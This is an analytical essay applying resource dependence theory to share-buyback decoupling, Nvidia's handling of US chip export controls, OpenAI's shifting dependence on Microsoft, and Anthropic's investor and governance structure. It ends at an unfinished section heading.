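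Companies with powerful chief executives were less likely to follow through on buyback plans. Westphal and Zajac measured this power by how long the chief executive had served relative to the directors, how many directors had joined during their tenure, whether they also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Where the chief executive was about one standard deviation more powerful than average, the company bought 0.4 percentage points fewer of the available shares each year, a difference that is statistically detectable but small next to the average of 9%.

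Ties to other companies made a larger difference. Suppose a company shares directors with firms that bought none of the shares in their recent buyback plans. According to the estimates, it would buy about two percentage points less each year than a similar company whose linked firms had bought all the shares they announced. Links to companies with unused pay plans affected buybacks almost as strongly. Both effects were larger under powerful chief executives.

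Directors seem to have learned from other boards that a company could announce a buyback plan, see its share price rise and keep the cash. If so, these companies copied the evasion of a practice, whereas imitation is usually expected to spread the practice itself. Like-minded companies may also choose the same directors, which would produce some of the same pattern without any learning.

The influence of chief executives fits the coalition view in resource dependence theory. Investors wanted the cash, chief executives wanted to decide how to spend it, and the balance of power on the board affected who got their way. The formal buyback policy satisfied investors without changing the dominant coalition's goals.

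### Oliver's five responses

Christine Oliver tried to combine the two theories in a 1991 article. She thought institutional theorists had made organisations look too passive, and she listed five ways of responding to outside pressure. For a company whose investors want a large buyback, they might look like this:

- Acquiescence: the company buys the shares.
- Compromise: it negotiates a smaller buyback.
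- Avoidance: it announces the full amount and buys little. Decoupling belongs here.
- Defiance: it openly refuses and keeps the cash.
- Manipulation: it tries to change the demand or the people making it, for instance by offering an investor a board seat or campaigning against buybacks.

Oliver expected organisations to resist pressure more when they depend little on whoever applies it, when the demands conflict with each other or with the organisations' own goals, and when complying would reduce their freedom. She expected less resistance when the law backs a demand or most other organisations have already complied. Her predictions partly answer Nienhüser's complaint that Pfeffer and Salancik never derived which response a firm would choose.

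But Oliver's conditions can point in opposite directions. A company may depend heavily on its investors, which favours acquiescence, while its managers badly want to keep control of the cash, which favours resistance. Her list does not settle which will prevail. Westphal and Zajac's results suggest that the choice between acquiescence and avoidance depends partly on who holds power inside the company and whether those people have seen avoidance work elsewhere.

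### When a formal policy becomes real

Since January 2004, US companies have had to report their actual share purchases every quarter. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (2007) tracked 365 buyback programmes announced that year and found that companies had become more likely to complete them.

Resource dependence theory predicts this when a resource holder can see a firm's conduct more clearly. Managers' goals need not have changed, so it looks more like accommodation than goal change. Disclosure may also have discouraged empty announcements, which would raise the completion rate without companies buying any more shares. And comparing programmes before and after a rule cannot exclude other causes, such as companies having more cash to spend.

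A policy that exists only on paper can take effect when personnel change, even if monitoring doesn't improve. In 2010 András Tilcsik described a government agency in a post-communist country that formally adopted a new budgeting system while its officials went on allocating money in the old way. The people the agency hired to run the new system believed in it, and as they gained influence and older officials left, the agency began to actually use it. This was only one agency, but the case suggests that a policy adopted for appearances can change an organisation's goals if keeping up those appearances requires hiring people who believe in the policy.

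## Nvidia and the management of dependence on government

Nvidia designs the chips that train and run most large AI systems, and since 2022 the US government has changed the rules on Nvidia's sales to China at least six times. These export controls leave less room for evasion than a promised share buyback does, because shipping a restricted chip without a licence can be a crime, whereas a company that announces a buyback and then keeps its cash usually breaks no law.

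Most of the tactics Pfeffer and Salancik list for managing dependence do not work on a government. A firm cannot buy the government or get the same licence from another supplier. Moving production abroad may not help either. Nvidia's most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, but US rules still apply to them because their design and manufacture rely on American technology. That leaves political action, the last tactic on the list, which researchers call corporate political activity. Pfeffer and Salancik wrote of a "created environment" because a firm that succeeds at this changes the rules it works under.

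Governments depend on firms too, for jobs, taxes, campaign money and technical knowledge. Their branches and departments also have different aims. One department may grant a licence that another opposes and Congress would like to forbid, so a firm can seek help from several parts of government but may also face opposition from several.

### Whether political activity pays

Amy Hillman's *Politicians on the Board of Directors* (2005) compared US companies in heavily and lightly regulated industries. The heavily regulated companies had more former politicians on their boards, as one would expect if a board's makeup reflects the company's dependence on government. In both groups, companies with former politicians performed better on stock-market measures, and the link was stronger in the heavily regulated group. But successful companies may simply find it easier to attract well-known directors.

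Share prices around unexpected events give better evidence of whether political connections affect a company's value. Goldman, Rocholl and So (2009), in *Do Politically Connected Boards Affect Firm Value?*, sorted S&P 500 companies by whether their directors had ties to the Republican or the Democratic Party. Share prices rose abnormally when a company announced the nomination of a politically connected director. After the Republicans won the very close 2000 presidential election, companies with Republican ties gained value and companies with Democratic ties lost it. Companies had not changed their boards in response to the result, so the difference cannot be due to better companies attracting better directors. A Republican win might still have favoured industries where Republican directors were common, so the comparison has to allow for industry.

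These are investors' guesses about what connections are worth. In a 2013 study, the same three economists found that after the Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994, companies with ties to the winning party gained government contracts relative to those with ties to the losing party. British companies can appoint sitting politicians, and in *Political access boosts company performance*, Homroy (2019) reports that nearly half of the 50 largest listed ones had ties to a sitting Member of Parliament. He and Colin Green used a May 2002 change that relaxed the rules on Members with outside interests to study these connections, and concluded that they significantly benefit companies.

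A 2011 meta-analysis by Sean Lux, Russell Crook and David Woehr combined 78 studies of corporate political activity and found that it was, on average, linked to better company performance. But Michael Hadani and Douglas Schuler studied 943 US companies from 1998 to 2008 for *In Search of El Dorado* (2013) and found that those that invested more in politics had lower market performance. Companies with former officials on their boards also did worse in the stock market than those without, though their accounting profits were about the same. Hadani and Schuler suspect that some managers spend shareholders' money on politics for reasons of their own.

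They found an exception in regulated industries, where political spending was associated with better market performance. This partly reconciles their results with the earlier ones, because it suggests that political activity mainly benefits firms that depend heavily on government. The findings still conflict on former officials at lightly regulated companies, where Hillman found a benefit.

A firm's performance is also a poor measure of whether defensive lobbying works. Suppose a new rule would cost a firm $5 billion, and lobbying reduces the loss to $3 billion. The lobbying saved the firm $2 billion, but the firm will still do worse than a competitor that faced no new rule and spent nothing. For a company in Nvidia's position, even efforts that usually fail can be worth making. If a $1 million donation reduced the chance of a $4.5 billion loss by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save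 $4.5 million on average.

### Chips built to fit the rules

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its two best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China, and general rules followed in October. Nvidia's sales to China, including Hong Kong, were $5.8 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, or 21% of its revenue. Two years later they were $17.1 billion, but only 13% of revenue, because sales elsewhere had grown faster. These figures cover all products, including chips for games, so they overstate how much revenue the licence requirement put at risk.

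| Date | What the government did | How Nvidia responded |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2022 | Required licences for the A100 and H100 | Introduced the A800 and H800 for China |
| October 2023 | Extended the controls to the A800 and H800 | Designed the H20 |
| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20 | Took a $4.5 billion charge and asked for licences |
| July–August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20, expecting 15% of the revenue | Accepted the terms |
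| December 2025–January 2026 | Agreed to consider sales of the stronger H200, with a 25% charge | Sought Chinese orders |

The 2022 rules caught chips that combined high computing power with very fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the A800's links from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and left its computing power alone. The 2023 rules dropped the test of link speed and relied on "total processing performance" and on how much of it a chip packed into its area. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic, that is

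1,979 × 8 = 15,832

One of the new thresholds was 2,400, and the H20 scored just below it, at 2,368. Nvidia gave the chip fast memory, which made it more useful for running trained AI models than one would expect from its score.

US export rules were meant to keep advanced computing power out of China. Nvidia obeyed their technical limits, which officials could check against a specification sheet, but continued to sell as much computing power as those limits allowed. It did this openly and legally, in a very clear case of accommodation. When the government allowed a stronger chip, Nvidia tried to sell it, so three years of restrictions do not seem to have changed the company's goal.

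Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that she would quickly restrict any chip redesigned to stay within a threshold while still letting China do AI. Nvidia's H20 was such a chip, yet it could be sold to China without a licence for more than a year. When a resource holder writes a precise rule, the firm can work out the least it must do to comply, but a vague rule would have left Nvidia and its customers unsure which sales were legal.

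### What Nvidia gave the White House

Nvidia had no former elected politician on its board in 2025. It reported only about $640,000 of federal lobbying in 2024, when its revenue was approaching $130 billion a year. It spent several times as much on lobbying in 2025, but its main political asset was its co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, who dealt with President Trump in person.

Huang's early efforts failed. Nvidia gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and in early April 2025 Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, the president's Florida club, where guests reportedly paid $1 million each. NPR reported on 9 April that, after the dinner, the administration had dropped its plan to restrict the H20. The same day, the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence. The following week Nvidia announced that it and its manufacturing partners would produce up to $500 billion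 of AI equipment in the United States within four years, but the licence requirement stayed in place.

Huang met Trump again in July, and a few days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the change to trade talks in which the United States wanted rare-earth magnets from China. Huang may have persuaded Trump, or China may have obtained the concession by restricting the supply of magnets that American factories needed. Both explanations could be true, since Trump would have found Huang's arguments convenient if he needed something to offer Beijing.

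The government still hadn't issued any licences when Huang returned to the White House in early August. It began issuing them within days, and Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had negotiated him down.

This concession cost Nvidia little. If an H20 sold for $12,000, the government would receive $1,800 and Nvidia would keep $10,200. Nvidia had already written off much of its H20 stock as unsaleable, so it would otherwise have earned almost nothing from those chips, and it would have gained from the deal even if the government had taken half. Trump settled for 15%, which suggests that he either did not know this or also wanted the sales to happen.

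An export licence is supposed to depend on whether the export endangers national security, and a payment doesn't make the chip less dangerous. Agreeing to pay also hurt Nvidia by helping establish that the government could charge for permission. The price rose in December, when Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much stronger H200 in return for 25% of the sales. In January 2026 the administration collected its share through a tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way abroad, which avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports. Pfeffer and Salancik had warned that giving in to one demand encourages further ones.

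Nvidia earned very little from either agreement at first because the Chinese government objected. Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and then discouraged Chinese firms from buying it. Sales of the chip were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that it had not yet earned any revenue from H200 sales to China and did not know whether China would let the chips in. By then it had spent a year winning over the U.S. government, but it still depended on the Chinese government for access to buyers in China.

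### Who moved whom

The government changed what Nvidia designed, how much it paid and where it promised to build. Nvidia also seems to have had some influence on the government's reasoning. Huang had long argued that selling chips to China would keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology, whereas a ban would help Chinese chipmakers. By the summer of 2025, Lutnick was publicly making a similar case. This is only weak evidence that Huang changed anyone's mind, because an official who wanted a deal for other reasons would also repeat arguments that supported it.

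Nvidia's influence in Congress is easier to see, because other powerful companies were on the opposite side. The proposed GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported it. Nvidia lobbied against it, and Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. A company that was only accommodating its resource holders should have hesitated to oppose such large customers. But chips were scarce and had few good substitutes, so Microsoft and Amazon could hardly punish Nvidia by buying elsewhere.

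A more serious allegation concerns the enforcement of export controls. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, on suspicion of helping to route Nvidia chips to China. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises a New York Times account from unnamed officials. In August 2025, the month of the 15% deal, Nvidia's top lawyer reportedly contacted the investigators and told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the senior official in charge of export controls, had given permission. Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026) reports that the inquiry then stalled. The case later moved to the Justice Department at that department's request.

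According to Mollman (2026), in *Trump calls for Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia faces new scrutiny*, the Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book" and told Newsweek that Kessler had given Nvidia no prior authorisation. No charges are public. If the Times account is right, Nvidia may have used its standing with senior officials to weaken the monitoring that the chip rules depend on. That would be more useful to a regulated firm than a change in the rules, because outsiders would be less likely to notice. But companies' lawyers often contact investigators, and the transfer could have ordinary reasons.

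### The licence rule of November 2026

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. Reports had linked him to a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities believed to be a Chinese intelligence asset, which Beijing denied. Later reports linked him to an affair with a Nvidia executive who reported to him. Nvidia made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive. Reuters suggested that his departure could have far-reaching consequences for chip export policy because he had been close to Trump and had pushed for access to China (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom*, The Straits Times, 2026).

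Three days later the Commerce Department released a new rule, which took effect on 19 November. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in a data centre abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, across one data centre or several linked ones. An H100 scores 15,832 on this measure, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, a small cluster for an AI developer.

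The rule still applies after the chips are first sold, so a data centre that later takes on large Chinese customers may also need a licence. Centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get one. The rule also extends the licence requirement to chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for American-owned buyers. In all these places, a customer could have used Nvidia's chips to do work for Chinese companies.

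The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This is not an estimate of Nvidia's losses, because some of the money would have gone to data-centre owners and Nvidia may sell the same chips to someone else while demand is high.

Huang's resignation probably does not explain why Nvidia lost its protection. Officials could hardly have written such a detailed rule in three days, so the resignation can at most have affected its timing. Trump was also still friendly to Huang, and on 20 November, the day after the rule took effect, he urged Nvidia to take Huang back. Morrison Foerster instead mention global attention to chip smuggling and predictions of close scrutiny from Congress, where the Democrats had just won both chambers.

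Who wrote the rule may matter more. Commerce normally writes export controls, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes this one to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council without giving a reason. Perhaps others in the administration no longer trusted Commerce to handle Nvidia. Either way, influence over the president or one department didn't give Nvidia influence over the whole government.

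Nvidia did gain something from the same rule, which formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of Joe Biden's presidency. Nvidia had publicly attacked the scheme, and Trump's officials had already declined to enforce it. The company's arguments seem to have worked best where the administration had its own reasons to agree. On China, Nvidia had won permission to sell particular chips but had not lastingly changed what the government wanted to prevent.

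### The White House between contractors and Congress

On 19 November House Democrats wrote to Lutnick to ask what influence Nvidia had over the Megaspeed inquiry, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026), a Reuters report. The next day Trump signed an executive order that could make such questions harder to pursue with any government contractor.

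According to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to coordinate with White House on congressional inquiries* (2026), the order requires contractors and subcontractors to immediately tell the White House, and the agency they work for, about any request from Congress concerning their work or communications with the executive branch. They must withhold whatever the administration considers protected by executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal deliberations confidential. Contractors that refuse may lose their contracts and be suspended or debarred from new ones. About 100,000 companies hold federal contracts. Contractors must also coordinate "appropriate responses" with officials, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026).

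The administration says the order is meant to protect confidential information, and argues that agencies will stop sharing sensitive material with contractors if Congress can obtain it from the contractors. That concern is partly reasonable, but Higham (2026), in *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*, notes that the order came shortly before Democrats were due to take control of Congress, with plans to investigate matters such as corporate donations to Trump's White House construction projects. Huang has said that Nvidia contributed to one of these projects, a new ballroom.

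The order affects one way of managing dependence, turning to one part of the government for protection against another, but leaves lobbying, donations and political hiring alone. Suppose an agency pressures a contractor to accept an unfair price. The contractor can still complain to a senator, but if the senator then asks it for documents, it must alert the White House and may have to withhold some of them. The agency will soon learn that the contractor is a likely source of the complaint, and the contractor knows this before deciding whether to complain.

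Wry and colleagues point out that Pfeffer and Salancik counted information among the resources that give one organisation influence over another. Contractors know much about how the executive branch spends money, and Congress needs that knowledge to supervise the branch. The White House is using its control of contracts to restrict what contractors can offer Congress, a rival resource holder. It has also made their dealings with Congress visible to itself, which is one of the conditions for effective outside control.

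The administration had threatened similar penalties in its March order on contractors' diversity programmes, and the Defense Department's dispute with the AI developer Anthropic also involved contract terms. Those conflicts were about how firms treat employees or what they sell, while the November order is about how firms deal with another branch of government.

Firms will probably respond differently depending on how much they sell to the government. Lockheed Martin, the defence manufacturer, gets nearly three-quarters of its sales from the government and could not survive in its present form if it were debarred for long. Nvidia helps to supply supercomputers for the Energy Department, so the order probably covers it, but it could lose that business without much harm. Nvidia depends on the executive branch mostly for export licences. The order does not threaten those, but a company waiting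 for a licence has an obvious reason to avoid annoying those who grant it.

Congress can also punish a company that ignores a subpoena. Tillipman (2026) writes in *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority* that contractors must choose between an "existential risk" to their business now and contempt proceedings later. This timing favours the White House, because an agency can stop work on a contract quickly, while a dispute over executive privilege may take years to resolve in court. However, the penalties in the order are not automatic, and an agency that urgently needs what a contractor makes will find it hard to impose them.

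## OpenAI and Microsoft

Most AI developers rent Nvidia's chips from cloud companies, which buy them in bulk. From 2019, Microsoft was the only cloud supplier to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It was also OpenAI's largest investor and sold OpenAI's models. A quarrel with Microsoft therefore threatened OpenAI's funding, computing power and sales at once, whereas a firm that quarrels with its bank can usually still count on its suppliers and customers.

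OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but capped their profits. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and Microsoft had no vote on the board.

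### What Microsoft could demand and see

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and reportedly promised another $10 billion in January 2023. By early 2025 its total had reached $13.75 billion, according to the US Federal Trade Commission staff study *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that much of the money came as credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

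The study calls this "circular spending", and it makes an investment much less risky. Suppose Microsoft gives OpenAI $1 billion in credits for computing power that costs Microsoft $600 million to provide. Microsoft has then paid $600 million for a $1 billion stake. If OpenAI fails, Microsoft can rent the machines to someone else. One unnamed cloud company in the study made this point in its internal documents.

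The table shows how the main terms changed. The API is the paid service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

| Date | What OpenAI had to do | What Microsoft could see or use |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Use only Azure as its cloud; accept a limit on raising capital | Extensive rights over OpenAI's work |
| January 2023 | Keep all research, products and the API on Azure | The same, plus a non-voting seat on the board from late 2023 to July 2024 |
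| January 2025 | Give Microsoft first refusal on new computing capacity; keep the API on Azure | Models and infrastructure, for use in Microsoft's products |
| October 2025 | Buy another $250 billion of Azure services; keep the API on Azure until AGI | Models and products until 2032; research methods until AGI or 2030 |
| April 2026 | Launch products first on Azure in most cases; share revenue until 2030, up to a cap | Models and products until 2032, but no longer exclusively |

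Because Microsoft had first refusal, OpenAI could buy new capacity elsewhere only if Microsoft chose not to supply it. Microsoft (2025) announced that it had "approved" OpenAI's plan to build its own capacity, which implies that it could have refused. Microsoft could also veto OpenAI's conversion to an ordinary profit-making company. According to Fortune (2025), this restructuring took nearly a year to negotiate and reportedly caused tension between the two companies.

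It is harder to establish how much Microsoft could see, because the FTC staff also studied Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic and removed names to protect commercial secrets. In at least one of the three partnerships, the cloud company got advance notice of important decisions, and in at least one it saw weekly revenue figures. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Microsoft may have had all of these rights or only some.

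The published terms mostly cover where OpenAI buys computing power, where it sells its models and who else may use its work, not what it researches. The main exception was that, under the earlier agreements, OpenAI's board could decide that the company had achieved AGI, and Microsoft would have no rights to that technology. This gave the nonprofit a way to put its mission ahead of its largest investor's interests.

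OpenAI gave up most of that power in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft's rights would cover models developed afterwards. Six months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's revenue payments would no longer depend on its technical progress.

### The five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft found out only minutes before the public did. Over the weekend Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, but the board hired Emmett Shear as chief executive. Microsoft then announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would join it to run a new research group. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed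 a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back.

The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, and no court or shareholder overruled it. But it could not make employees stay. If they had left, the directors would have controlled a company with valuable models and almost nobody to improve or run them.

Capital mattered too, because Microsoft was paying its investment in instalments and still had money to withhold. Even at the end of 2025 it had paid only $11.7 billion of a promised $13 billion, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of Microsoft's quarterly filing. Other investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Employees who expected that sale to collapse without Altman had a financial reason to want him back, whatever they thought of his leadership.

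Microsoft did not publicly threaten to cut off OpenAI's computing power. It could gain more by offering it to OpenAI's staff. The FTC study cites an interview that week in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, claimed that if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue alone. He was probably exaggerating about the people, but his claim about the rights and computing power was plausible.

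The order of events partly supports the view that employees mattered more than Microsoft. The board held out against Microsoft and the other investors all weekend, and gave way only after nearly all the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave. Even Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it. AI researchers were in such demand that most could have found work elsewhere.

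However, the letter relied on Microsoft's assurance that it had jobs for everyone. Without that offer, the staff would probably have scattered among several companies and lost access to the models they had built, and some might have stayed to avoid this. Microsoft's offer let them leave together and continue much the same work, which made the threat far more credible. The employees were probably the resource the board needed most, and Microsoft's capital and compute made it easier for them to act together.

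Pfeffer and Salancik's coalition view predicts this outcome quite well, since the groups that brought in scarce resources prevailed over directors who brought in few. But the directors' authority gave them some leverage in the negotiations. Altman and Brockman lost their board seats, Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct, and Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had dismissed him, stayed on. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

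After the crisis, Microsoft got an observer seat on OpenAI's board. The seat carried no vote, but it would have given Microsoft some warning of another dismissal. Microsoft gave it up in July 2024, when competition authorities were examining the partnership, and OpenAI promised to keep Microsoft informed through regular meetings.

### Finding other partners

By October 2024 OpenAI's leaders were reportedly complaining that Microsoft was too slow to supply servers. OpenAI had already begun to look elsewhere, and its main moves since then cover most of the resources it needs:

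- **Cloud computing.** It signed contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. The Oracle contract is reportedly worth $300 billion.
- **Data centres.** In January 2025 it launched Stargate, a programme to build data centres with the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and others.
- **Chips.** In October 2025 it agreed to develop its own chips with Broadcom and to buy large numbers from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor. AMD gave it the right to acquire up to about 10% of AMD's shares if it met certain targets.
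- **Capital.** SoftBank became a major investor in 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank.

In exchange for some of this freedom, OpenAI had to promise to buy more from Microsoft. GeekWire described Microsoft as giving up its right of first refusal in return for the certainty of the $250 billion Azure contract. Buying more from a supplier is an odd way to reduce dependence on it, but it makes sense for a company that expects its need for computing power to grow several times over. OpenAI could buy far more from Microsoft than before and still get most of its supply from others.

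Several of the new partners have more than one role. Amazon invests in OpenAI and sells it computing power, and Nvidia invests in it and makes the chips it uses. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) notes that some circular arrangements like these may indicate that companies are financing one another in ways that inflate their market value. These overlapping roles also mean that losing an investor could still disrupt OpenAI's supply of computing power, although it could now turn to other suppliers.

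Microsoft has made similar moves. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, to run its consumer AI business, and in August 2025 it introduced language models of its own. In September it began offering Anthropic's models in its Copilot assistant. The October agreement freed it to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. By July 2026 Microsoft was moving towards a mix of its own and outside models, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026). Its stake in Anthropic had added $3.2 billion to its profit that quarter.

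One of the cloud companies in the FTC study described its partnership internally as a bridge until its own model was competitive. The study does not name the company, but the description fits what Microsoft has done since.

### Who needs whom now

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's largest announced cloud contracts were worth about $610 billion, made up of $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion with Amazon and $22 billion with CoreWeave. Microsoft's share was 41%, down from close to 100% under the exclusive agreement.

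Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI has grown. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026. That was about 11% of Microsoft's revenue and more than it made from Xbox. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ*, put the figure for the year to June at $24.1 billion. TechCrunch's *Microsoft gained $7.6 billion from OpenAI last quarter* reported that OpenAI also accounted for 45% of the $625 billion of work that Microsoft's customers had contracted for but not yet paid for.

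These shares give a rough estimate of how the relationship has changed:

| | OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft | Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI | Power imbalance | Mutual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 100 | Under 1 | About 100 | About 100 |
| 2025–2026, using Microsoft's revenue | 41 | 11 | 30 | 52 |
| 2025–2026, using Microsoft's future contracts | 41 | 45 | 4, in OpenAI's favour | 86 |

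Microsoft's advantage has shrunk on both measures. The change in mutual dependence is less clear, since it fell by nearly half on one measure and only slightly on the other. The contracts probably overstate how much Microsoft needs OpenAI, because OpenAI may never be able to pay for everything it has promised to buy. The revenue figure probably understates it, because investors value Microsoft partly for its AI business. Around 70% of that business's revenue depends on OpenAI, according to *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026).

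The estimates for OpenAI are no more precise, because they leave out contracts of unknown size and the contracts they include run for different periods. In February 2026 OpenAI promised to buy another $100 billion of computing power from Amazon, which would reduce Microsoft's share to about 35%. But shares do not measure how much damage a sudden break between the companies would do. Microsoft could survive losing 11% of its revenue, while OpenAI would struggle to replace its Azure capacity within a few months.

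In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Microsoft warned investors that some of its AI partners were also competitors and large Azure customers, and that it had "limited ability to control or influence third parties". The warning seems accurate, although companies list every possible risk in such reports. In April 2026, Microsoft let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud company, after refusing for years.

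### Which goals changed

OpenAI has pursued AGI throughout, but it has largely given up an early ambition to share its work. Microsoft probably did not start this change. In a 2016 email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the technology advanced. OpenAI's 2018 charter also predicted that safety concerns would reduce what it published. Microsoft may have reinforced the change later. The October 2025 agreement allows OpenAI to release some models for anyone to download and run, which suggests that the earlier terms restricted this.

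OpenAI also promised in 2015 to work without needing to generate a financial return. By 2017, its leaders were discussing a profit-making company because they had concluded that AGI would cost billions of dollars. As with Seagate's 3.5-inch drive, the need for resources influenced the decision before any resource holder had demanded anything. The cap on profits, which limited Microsoft's share to a reported $92 billion, was an attempt to raise the money without making profit the main goal.

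There is better evidence that investors helped to end the cap. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank's approval of a further $22.5 billion also depended on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025 and replaced the capped profit rights with ordinary shares, of which Microsoft got about 27%. Even so, OpenAI's leaders chose to seek such large sums and accepted the conditions. The evidence ties the timing and form of the change to investors, but the leaders may have wanted it anyway.

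In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would give up control of the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit and could have challenged the restructuring. According to Fortune, California's attorney general said he had also secured commitments to prioritise safety. OpenAI needed the investors' money and the states' consent, and it found a structure that satisfied both. This looks like accommodation of two resource holders, but it does not show how much OpenAI's leaders valued the nonprofit's control for its own sake.

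OpenAI stopped using Azure exclusively once it had other suppliers and Microsoft's consent, so exclusivity was never a goal in itself. OpenAI's commercial ambitions are harder to interpret because they have kept growing as Microsoft's hold has weakened. That could mean that making money has become a goal in itself, or that OpenAI is now accommodating SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia. The best test would be to see what OpenAI did if it had enough money to turn investors away, but the cost of building AI has so far grown faster than OpenAI's ability to pay for it alone.

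## Anthropic, its investors and the US Department of Defense

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also gets much of its money and computing power from the same few companies. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 and have tried to take outside resources without giving the providers control. In 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of Defense, a customer that can apply pressure through the law as well as its purchases.

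### Money without votes

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes who controls the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors, and existing trustees choose new trustees.

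A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Suppliers that invest mostly hold Class N stock, which has the same claim on profits as ordinary stock but no vote on general matters. An outsider who bought every ordinary share still could not elect a director without the founders' support. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust is a weaker check on the founders themselves, who can overrule it with the employees' support.

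Amazon and Google supported Anthropic without getting a board seat, which suggests that they wanted its shares and business enough to accept weak terms. The table gives the main terms after the public offering. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, took the minimum purchases from an amended version of the filing.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in Anthropic | 14.6% | 13.4% |
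| Votes on general matters | None | None |
| Minimum Anthropic must spend on computing power | $110.0 billion by April 2036 | $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Further financing | Up to $15 billion, as new computing capacity reaches agreed milestones | Up to $10 billion, part of which Google can defer if revenue falls short |

The October filing also described ownership limits of 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google. But each investor can waive its own limit, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Amazon now owns more than 12%.

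### What suppliers can still do

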